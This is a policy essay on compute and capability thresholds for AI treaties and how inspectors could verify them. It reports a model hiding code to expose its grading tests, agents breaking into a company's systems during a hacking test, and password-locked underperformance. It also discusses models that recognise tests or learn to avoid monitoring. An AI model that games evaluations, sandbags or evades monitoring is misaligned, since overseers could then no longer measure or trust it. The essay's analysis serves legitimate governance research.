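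Some of this spread comes from different aims. The institute wants to keep new models below today's frontier, while a ban at 10²⁷ with licences from 10²⁵ lets developers go well beyond the models of 2024 under supervision. If the drafters agreed on an aim, their figures might be closer together, but they would still have no estimate of how much compute a dangerous model takes. The plutonium experts shared an aim and had a common physical quantity to estimate, since they were all working out how much metal a bomb needs and how large a margin to leave.

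### How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute arrived at 10²⁴

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figures are the easiest to examine because it has published the reasoning behind them. Its proposed agreement would halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until someone can build it safely. The institute's staff would rather limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because a model's capabilities become known only after training, when the model may already be impossible to contain.

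They want the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. They write that "unfortunately, nobody knows" how high a threshold is too high. They add that current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, since AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

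They argue that this ignorance calls for caution. A driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but not how far away, should brake hard. So they set the limit well below the compute used to train the leading models of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which they class as near the frontier, used about four times the permitted compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times. They estimate that a training run at the limit costs around a million dollars, which is consistent with Heim and Koessler's prices.

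The fog argument supports a low limit, but it would support 10²³ just as well as 10²⁴. It also relies on the assumption that little would be lost by stopping, which a government that hopes to gain from AI will dispute. Experience with larger models is better evidence for 10²⁴. Developers have trained models with several times that much compute, and the institute's staff believe that even today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns them. This evidence comes from models built with existing methods, so it weakens as methods improve.

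The staff call the limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. Inspectors would check that runs above 10²² FLOP used only methods from before the agreement. Nobody would check smaller runs, so the staff are also betting that new methods developed in secret could not produce a superintelligence with less than 10²² FLOP.

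The 10²² level has a practical reason too. It is high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users will not cross it by accident.

The limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training restricts how much people can improve the older models they may keep. It comes with no separate derivation, and it is strict by recent standards. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1 went into post-training. On the institute's estimate of that model's total compute, this is 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the limit.

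### What 16 chips can do

The agreement would also require monitoring of any cluster of 16 or more H100s. The institute calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A run that long would be unprecedented and might be noticed.

The arithmetic is right for chips that never wait. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so:

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 730 days

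Real training achieves 20% to 60% of the rated speed, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40%, the run would take five years. But some developers have started to train with 8-bit numbers, which typically doubles the speed.

| Speed of 16 H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, full speed | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
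| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 9 days | 3 months | 2½ years |

Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, so the cluster limit protects the 10²⁴ ban fairly well. It protects the other two thresholds much less. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could pass the 10²² monitoring level in under three weeks and break the post-training ban within about half a year. The weaker protection matters most for the post-training ban, because someone could start from an old model that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to build.

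The institute's staff concede that a cluster of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. They accept that a higher limit would be easier to police, since 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, but they chose not to give much weight to this. A limit based on what inspectors can find would be much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, and that detection gets much harder below that size. At 40% utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, more than a hundred times the institute's limit.

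### What would make each figure wrong

The reasons that drafters have given, or seem to have relied on, differ in what would show that a figure was a mistake.

| Justification | Where it appears | The figure is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Today's frontier | EU's 10²⁵, US order's 10²⁶ | leading models fall below it, or many older ones are above it |
| Cost | the $100 million test in New York's first bill | small developers have to comply |
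| Administrative burden | the proposal to raise the EU figure to 10²⁶, the institute's 10²² | officials cannot examine all the models it covers, or hobbyists cross it |
| Precaution | the institute's 10²⁴ | somebody trains a dangerous model below it |
| Precedent | 10²⁶ in California and New York | other governments settle on a different figure |

Officials can check most of these reasons by counting models, companies or staff, and correct the figure if it is off. Precaution is the only one for which a wrong figure could result in a dangerous model, and nobody can count dangerous models in advance. A treaty ban relies most heavily on precaution. The figures in laws rest mainly on the other four reasons, so they offer little support for a treaty's figure beyond familiarity.

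### The dispute over compute as a proxy

All of these figures depend on the assumption that compute is a reasonable stand-in for danger. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, challenged it in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and Heim and Koessler wrote partly in reply to her.

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken this relationship, but they expect it to weaken slowly enough for regulators to adjust. They treat deliberate evasion as a separate problem, and argue that a developer who uses less compute to avoid a rule still gets a weaker model, whereas one who lowers a benchmark score might not make the model much less useful.

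Heim and colleagues were less confident on this point a year later, in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They noted that breakthroughs in methods tend to come suddenly, and that measuring their effect on the largest models is prohibitively expensive. A regulator might therefore not learn that a threshold was out of date until some time afterward.

Another objection is that compute poorly tracks capability gained after pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler replied that such improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, and that some of them work better on larger models. They suggested counting only pre-training compute and setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future gains. The 2025 study instead recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the parameters of the released model. It accepts that the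 link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and says that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier. It also warns that compute thresholds would no longer work as a preventive tool if developers stopped training new base models and kept improving old ones with little compute, though it found no sign of this at the time.

Events have supported Hooker's objection on this point, so a regulator can infer less from a total in FLOP than in 2023. Compute is still useful, though, because the most capable models still come from developers with a great deal of it.

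Hooker also points to ambiguities in how to count compute, but the defenders of thresholds have good data on this point. Developers can estimate training compute from their hardware or from the size of the model and its data, and the two estimates usually agree within a factor of two. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the formula 6ND gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. That is accurate enough for the reporting duties in current law, but not for a ban.

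Heim and Koessler's most general reply is that Hooker misdescribes the thresholds in the US order and the AI Act, which mostly serve as the kind of first filter they recommend. They compare these thresholds with US pollution rules, under which a concentration above a set level prompts a full risk assessment. They also compare them with the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million users, though nobody thinks a platform becomes harmful at exactly that number.

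This reply defends thresholds used as filters, so it does not cover a treaty ban. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder metrics should trigger lighter duties and that stricter requirements should generally have higher thresholds. The institute's proposal does the opposite, since it would impose a ban at a tenth of the compute at which the EU requires notification.

The institute could reply that a filter only works if regulators can safely examine a model after training, and it doubts that they can. If one undetected superintelligence could be fatal, it makes sense to forbid many harmless models to prevent it. But if the more likely harms are ones that testing can catch before release, a ban at a low compute threshold gives up a great deal for little extra safety. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how bad the worst case is and how much warning there would be, and better measurements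 of compute would not settle it.

A ban also removes a way of correcting mistakes, because nobody can test a model that was never trained to show that it would have been harmless. The AI Act, by contrast, lets a developer train a model, test it and argue that it is safe. The institute's draft invites exceptions for particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but negotiators would have to base these on the purpose of the activity, not on what a particular model had turned out to do.

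## Thresholds defined by what an AI system can do

If governments want to ban AI systems that can break into well-defended computers on their own, they can make that ability a capability threshold in a treaty instead of guessing how many computing operations it takes to produce it. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend compute as a first filter but agree that capabilities correspond more closely to risk than compute does.

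A capability limit also keeps its meaning as methods improve, unlike a fixed FLOP limit. For example, a ban on models that can break into well-defended computers would still apply if that ability came from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, which a count of pre-training operations leaves out.

### Capability, risk and use

A risk threshold sets how much expected harm a regulator will tolerate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate that frequency because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes.

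Risk depends on safeguards as well as capability, so a more capable model can pose less risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much better at hacking than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But when testers used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra's greater ability puts it further over any capability threshold for hacking, while a risk threshold might treat it as the safer of the two because it refuses more often. The argument for using capability anyway is that safeguards can fail. Someone who steals a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing while keeping its hacking ability.

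A ban on uses restricts what people do with a model but not the model itself. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is an example. Such a ban gives little protection against a model that acts without instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no user had chosen to use them that way.

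### From a threat to a consequence

AI companies have written the most detailed capability thresholds so far. They wrote them to govern their own work, but thresholds in a treaty would need the same parts.

The first part is a threat scenario. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a scenario must end in severe harm, meaning that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. People must not already be able to cause the harm with existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example), and the harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. In the cyber scenario, someone uses AI to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, including military and industrial systems.

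The next part is the ability that would make the scenario possible. OpenAI describes it at two levels. At the High level, a model removes the bottlenecks that now limit the number of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
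- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal

Developers then have to test whether a model has the ability. OpenAI uses automated tests and slower studies by experts. For the automated tests, it chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and gives it the best available tools, to approximate what a skilled attacker could get the model to do. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to use the model.

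In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra because of its strong results in early tests. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol, and during the test it also found and used two unreported flaws.

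Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped from the browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

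OpenAI decided this by judgment rather than from a single score. The definition requires "many" critical systems, and the evidence that OpenAI described in public came from browser software and an operating system. The company had to judge that a model able to defeat these could defeat others. That inference is reasonable because browsers are among the best-defended programs in wide use, but a government whose own model was at stake could dispute it. OpenAI's framework allows such inferences, since its decisions reflect "holistic judgment" of all the evidence as well as test results.

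The last part of such a threshold is a consequence. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI did much of that work while Astra was in development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in. From 7 August, the company also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Across OpenAI's research, this kind of monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the work it covers.

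OpenAI then concluded that its safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, with restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The Critical result had delayed the release and led to extra protections, but had not permanently blocked it. OpenAI has since added safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

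OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran many of the tests, interpreted the results, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. It could also change the rules, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that it was doing so. Rival states would not leave all these decisions to the party that wants to build the model.

The parties to a treaty would also have to decide what happens when someone else crosses the threshold. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must stay stricter than the competitor's. A treaty should reduce the need for such a clause, but a state that distrusted its rival would probably ask for one.

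### What the parties would still have to choose

Someone still has to choose exactly where to set a capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths, but another drafter could have written hundreds or millions.

The pass mark involves a similar choice, partly because ability depends on how often a model may try. Suppose a model builds a working attack in 5% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

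1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 95% for 60. An attacker can often test an attack on a private copy of the software, so failures cost little except compute. Two governments could run the same test on the same model, and one could report a 5% success rate while the other reported near-certain success. Unless they agree on the number of attempts, they have not agreed on what the model can do.

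Capability thresholds also need a baseline. For help with biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and for AI research it compares progress with the pace of 2024. A fixed year makes gradual gains easier to notice. For example, if each new model makes researchers 20% faster than the previous one did, and a rule applies when a model doubles their speed, the rule would apply to the fourth model when 2024 is the baseline, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. It would never apply if each model were compared only with the previous one. The year itself has no special significance, and a country that was behind in 2024 might prefer a different one.

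A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for AI research if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (about four weeks instead of 20), at a pace that can be sustained for several months. This criterion is meant to detect roughly the process that would be self-sustaining above r = 1. But research could become self-sustaining before it was five times as fast, or reach that speed and then stall for lack of ideas. The factor of five is a judgment about when human oversight would no longer keep up.

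Test results also don't settle who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer exam questions about a subject without being much help to a person doing the practical work. He therefore wants tests so realistic that a pass would persuade policymakers to intervene. The same review covers treaty proposals by Miotti and Wasil, who would instead require developers to show that a model is safe, although they acknowledge that developers cannot yet fully do this.

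The disagreement matters most when tests are inconclusive, because Righetti's approach would let the developer continue and Miotti and Wasil's would stop it. OpenAI took the more cautious approach in August when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. The IAEA also defines its significant quantity by what it cannot rule out, but its experts could start from the critical mass when deciding how much doubt to allow, and no comparable calculation exists for hacking.

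### Red lines and international proposals

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and signed a list of red lines. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. Other red lines concern systems that seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, or mislead their developers about whether they could cross the other lines.

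The list mixes abilities with behaviour. Before a model's release, a tester can look for the ability to carry out a cyberattack, but a rule against seeking power concerns actions, so the clearest evidence of a breach would come after the model had acted.

Astra makes the cyber red line hard to interpret. Read literally, the red line would probably forbid any model at OpenAI's Critical level, yet OpenAI released Astra because it believed the safeguards were strong enough. A treaty would need to specify whether it bans every model with the cyber ability or only those whose users can access that ability despite the safeguards. Banning every such model would also deprive defenders of a useful tool for finding and repairing flaws.

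Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to the same procedure, but each could choose its own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China did not join that agreement, though a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had joined the company commitments.

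Some of this procedure has since become law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Another proposal, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would have states negotiate a broad convention with two risk thresholds. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods existed. States might sign such a convention quickly because its terms are so vague, but they would then have to argue about what "tolerable" means when a real model approached that level.

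In December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed a limit, and the limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argued that even a system with the right aims could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. In their view, society has to decide how far beyond human intelligence AI should go. They left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

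They want to base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss from the scaling laws:

perplexity = eˡᵒˢˢ

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a perplexity of about 7.10 for the best model that 10²⁴ FLOP can produce, 6.77 for 10²⁵ FLOP, and 6.55 for 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit on perplexity would apply to the finished model, so better pre-training methods would not weaken it as they weaken a limit on FLOP. But perplexity measures prediction, not hacking or any other dangerous ability, and these values are so close together that a small disagreement about the test text could matter more than a tenfold difference in compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories would have trouble comparing their values and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

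For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which it finds harder as models become more capable. Such a threshold marks the point where oversight starts to fail. A model could reach that point before or after it becomes able to cause great harm, and better monitoring would raise the threshold.

### Letting compute decide who is tested

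Capability tests are expensive and need a model to test, while developers know the compute in advance, so several designs use both.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty in which states regulate every model above a compute threshold but do not ban it automatically. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. The institutes would examine each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Auditors would also check the developer's security and risk management. If an institute was not convinced that the risk was acceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It would need both the United States and China to take part, and it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

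Because the compute threshold serves only as a filter here, setting it too low does less harm than it would in a ban. But the treaty doesn't define how much risk is "unacceptable", and institutes in different countries might apply different standards. The parties would agree on who decides and how, but would leave the hardest question, how much risk to accept, to the people they appoint.

The EU AI Act combines compute and capability differently. Besides its presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP, it has a provision, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission may consider benchmarks and other evidence. A smaller model with dangerous abilities is therefore not automatically exempt, whereas the conditional treaty's compute filter alone would exempt it.

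| Design | Which models it covers | What decides the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit | all above 10²⁴ FLOP | compute | forbids large models that would have been harmless |
| Conditional treaty | all above a compute threshold | institutes' judgment of the risk | misses dangerous models below the threshold |
| EU AI Act | those above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others that the Commission designates | a presumption from compute, which evidence of capability can override | officials first have to learn about the smaller models |
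| OpenAI's 2026 proposal | those about to pass a capability limit | whether the company can show adequate safeguards | nobody has settled who enforces it |

Using compute as a filter brings back some of the drift that a capability threshold was supposed to avoid. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after five years a model trained with 4 × 10²² FLOP can do what once took 10²⁵. It would fall below an unchanged filter, so nobody would test it. At the lowest estimate of the rate, 1.57 a year, the model would need about 10²⁴ FLOP. The definition of the dangerous ability would still be sound, but officials would apply it to fewer and fewer of the models that have the ability. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps only if officials know which ones to examine. Lowering the filter every year would also help, but it would require many more tests.

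The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that a test may come too late, which is a problem for any design that waits for a test. A capability threshold lets developers approach the dangerous level and relies on somebody noticing in time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make the institute's case for a halt instead, which they think could last decades.

The conditional treaty's tests during development are a partial answer. If institutes tested a model each time its training compute doubled, they would test it three times between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and its reducible loss would fall by only about 12% between consecutive tests. This schedule would work well if dangerous abilities grew steadily, but some abilities appeared abruptly and unpredictably in the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied. A model could therefore pass one test and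 exceed the capability threshold well before the next. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the pass mark below the level they consider dangerous, although they would also have to choose the size of that margin. The margin would protect them only if the tests accurately measured the model's abilities.

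## Whether states could verify a capability threshold

To verify a capability threshold, inspectors from one state would have to test another state's model and get a result that both states accept. Two laboratories that test the same model may get different results, because each has to make many choices about how to run the test.

### How much the result depends on the tester

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's skill at software work by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. To calculate this, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

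In June 2026, METR tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore published three estimates:

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
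|---|---|---|
| as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If a treaty set the limit at 50 hours, Sol would be legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under the other two. Each side could defend its choice of rule. Breaking into the grading system doesn't show that a model can do the programming, but it does show some skill at hacking, which the treaty may be meant to limit.

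METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI provided. That is reasonable for a tester on good terms with the company, but inspectors from a rival state could hardly base a finding on the developer's own figures.

The software around a model can matter even more than the scoring. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra on them with two harnesses (programs that show the model the game and pass on its moves). The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

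ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six settings for how much the model reasons. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. If the pass mark were 80%, Astra would pass at every setting with the Provider Adapter and at none with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize considers both results valid, because one compares models on equal terms and the other shows what Astra can do with its developer's tools. But people easily confuse them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9%, and news outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same.

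### What friendly governments found when they tested together

Government institutes have tried testing models jointly. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but not China. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, EU and Australian testers gave hacking tasks to two models, starting from the same settings and then changing one setting at a time.

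Adding instructions to the prompt or removing one of the models' tools mattered less than the testers expected, with no significant effect on the success rate. Without their tool for running Python programs, the models mostly found another way to run them, though on one benchmark they used 13 and 120 times as much text. A setting that makes answers more random hurt one model's performance, but the report is inconsistent about which model.

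The choice of benchmark mattered most. The better model solved about two-thirds of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark and about a tenth of those in Cybench, which is harder. A treaty banning models that can solve "half of all hacking tasks" would therefore have no definite meaning until the parties agreed on the tasks. Chance also played a large part. On about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others.

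Grading also caused disagreement. In another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, two AI models graded the answers alongside human graders. On the tasks in Farsi, they disagreed with the humans 22% and 27% of the time.

The parties to a treaty could settle most of this in an annex that fixed the tasks, the harness, the scoring and the number of attempts. They would still need enough tasks. Suppose two institutes each write a secret test of 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, and a model can solve half of all tasks of that kind. The standard error of each score is

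√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 7.9 percentage points

and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 11 points. To reduce that to 2 points, each institute would need about 1,250 tasks. That is expensive but possible, so poor repeatability alone doesn't rule out a capability threshold.

### What a test fails to bring out

Elicitation is testers' term for getting a model to show its abilities. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 until it changed two settings in the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. ARC Prize later included both settings in its Provider Adapter. An inspector who had used only the official harness would have reported about a third of the score the model could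 reach.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to correct that underestimate, but under a treaty that banned models above a certain score, a developer in the same position would have a strong reason to leave it uncorrected.

Fixing the test conditions in a treaty makes this problem worse. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring all models in the same way. But it warns that a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Letting testers experiment gets closer to the model's real limit but makes results harder to repeat. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The guide therefore suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning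 and keeping the rest for scoring.

A developer could also hide an ability, for example by training a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Inspectors can try to expose the ability by training the model a little further, but Harack and colleagues point out that this may become impossible. Researchers are developing models that resist further training so that criminals cannot remove their safeguards, and the same technique would prevent inspectors from training the model.

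A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Testers who used Hindi in the joint exercise also saw signs that a model suspected a simulation. Neither report measures how much this awareness changed the results. According to the International Network's guide, testers can check a model's output for remarks about testing, but a model that makes none may still have recognised the test. How to measure unspoken awareness is an open research question.

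METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. So a clean result could mean that a model is harmless or that it is good at hiding what it can do.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it would take one to five years to develop a way to prove that testers had drawn out enough of a model's ability. They add that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

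These problems weaken a finding of compliance much more than a finding of violation. If inspectors get a model to build a working attack on a well-defended computer, the other side can run the attack and see that it works. If the inspectors fail, they have shown only that their own methods did not produce an attack, so a state that complies has no sure way to prove it.

### Whether the result comes in time

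An inspector who tests only finished models may find a forbidden one after its developer has started using it. With diverted plutonium metal, inspectors have at least the seven to ten days it takes to make weapon parts. A finished AI model is ready to run and easy to copy, so the equivalent delay is close to zero.

Harack and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage but see some merit in late checks. The state under inspection may prefer a delay, and the parties could start by testing finished models and extend the checks to earlier stages as they gained experience.

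Institutes could test the model at intervals during training, as the conditional treaty would require, but its capabilities might jump suddenly between tests. Testing would also be difficult in practice, because to find out what a half-trained model could become, testers would have to put a copy through reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, and repeat this for each later version.

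Forecasting a new model's capabilities from earlier models takes less work than testing it. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that small further developments of similar models were unlikely to pose certain risks, such as AI systems automating AI research. It later estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. The forecast held, but the uncertainty was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes. METR also relied on the new model having no risky changes in its design or in what its training rewarded. Inspectors from a rival state would have to verify that too, and a developer that wanted to evade a limit might make such a change.

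A test between training and release comes soon enough if the danger is that members of the public will misuse the model, but too late if spies steal the model as soon as training ends or if it causes harm while its developer is using it internally. A test can also cause harm itself, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### How to test a model without exposing its secrets

Scher and Thiergart list three conditions for testing another country's model. Inspectors must have the right model, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure.

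To test Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement and let OpenAI review its text. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on secret information. METR therefore says that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A foreign inspectorate would need at least as much access, and the developer could have no veto over its conclusions. A government that gave this access to a model like Astra would be letting a rival use one of its best hacking tools.

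The inspectors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions in advance can train the model to fail them. Sharing a test can also spread the dangerous skill, because the marking scheme for a test on biological weapons would contain correct answers. The results may be sensitive too. A foreign inspector who watched Astra find the two unreported browser flaws could have learned what both were.

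Confidential computing might solve part of this problem. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it, the two sides agree on a program they have both examined. One side supplies the model and the other the questions. A protected part of the chip runs the program, and each side learns only the final result. The chip can also compute a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the model and its code, and sign it with a secret key. Inspectors can later check that the model in use has the same hash as the one they tested.

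Even a harmless change to the model changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a tamper-proof record of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

They consider the basic method nearly solved in theory and think it could be ready in one to four years. The main doubt is whether the chips are secure enough. In 2024, Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and the company had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. A government testing its own model in its own data centre would have plenty of opportunity to carry out such an attack. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also expects that the method would not be secure against every attack a state could attempt.

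The parties could instead run tests in a neutral data centre built and guarded jointly. This would protect the secrets better, but inspectors might struggle to confirm that the model brought there was the one the state was using at home.

Even if secrecy were perfect, it would make the test worse. A sealed program can run a fixed list of questions and report a score, but good elicitation requires testers to read what the model wrote, change the prompts and perhaps train the model further. In the joint exercise, the models ran into technical faults on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, and Seah and colleagues warn that this may have led them to underestimate the models. The researchers could see the faults because they had the full records. Inspectors who received only a score would have taken those failures as evidence of weakness.

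Scher and Thiergart suggest the two sides could jointly build an AI system to carry out the whole investigation and report only its conclusion. Both governments would then have to trust that system, which would itself need testing.

### Models that a state does not declare

Inspectors can test only the models they receive. In nuclear accounting, inspectors have a chance of noticing when plutonium is taken from a declared stock because less remains, although the accounts would also miss plutonium from a wholly secret reactor. Copying a model, by contrast, leaves the original intact, and a second, secret model does not affect the first one's test results. A state could therefore pass every inspection with its declared models and keep a stronger one for its own use.

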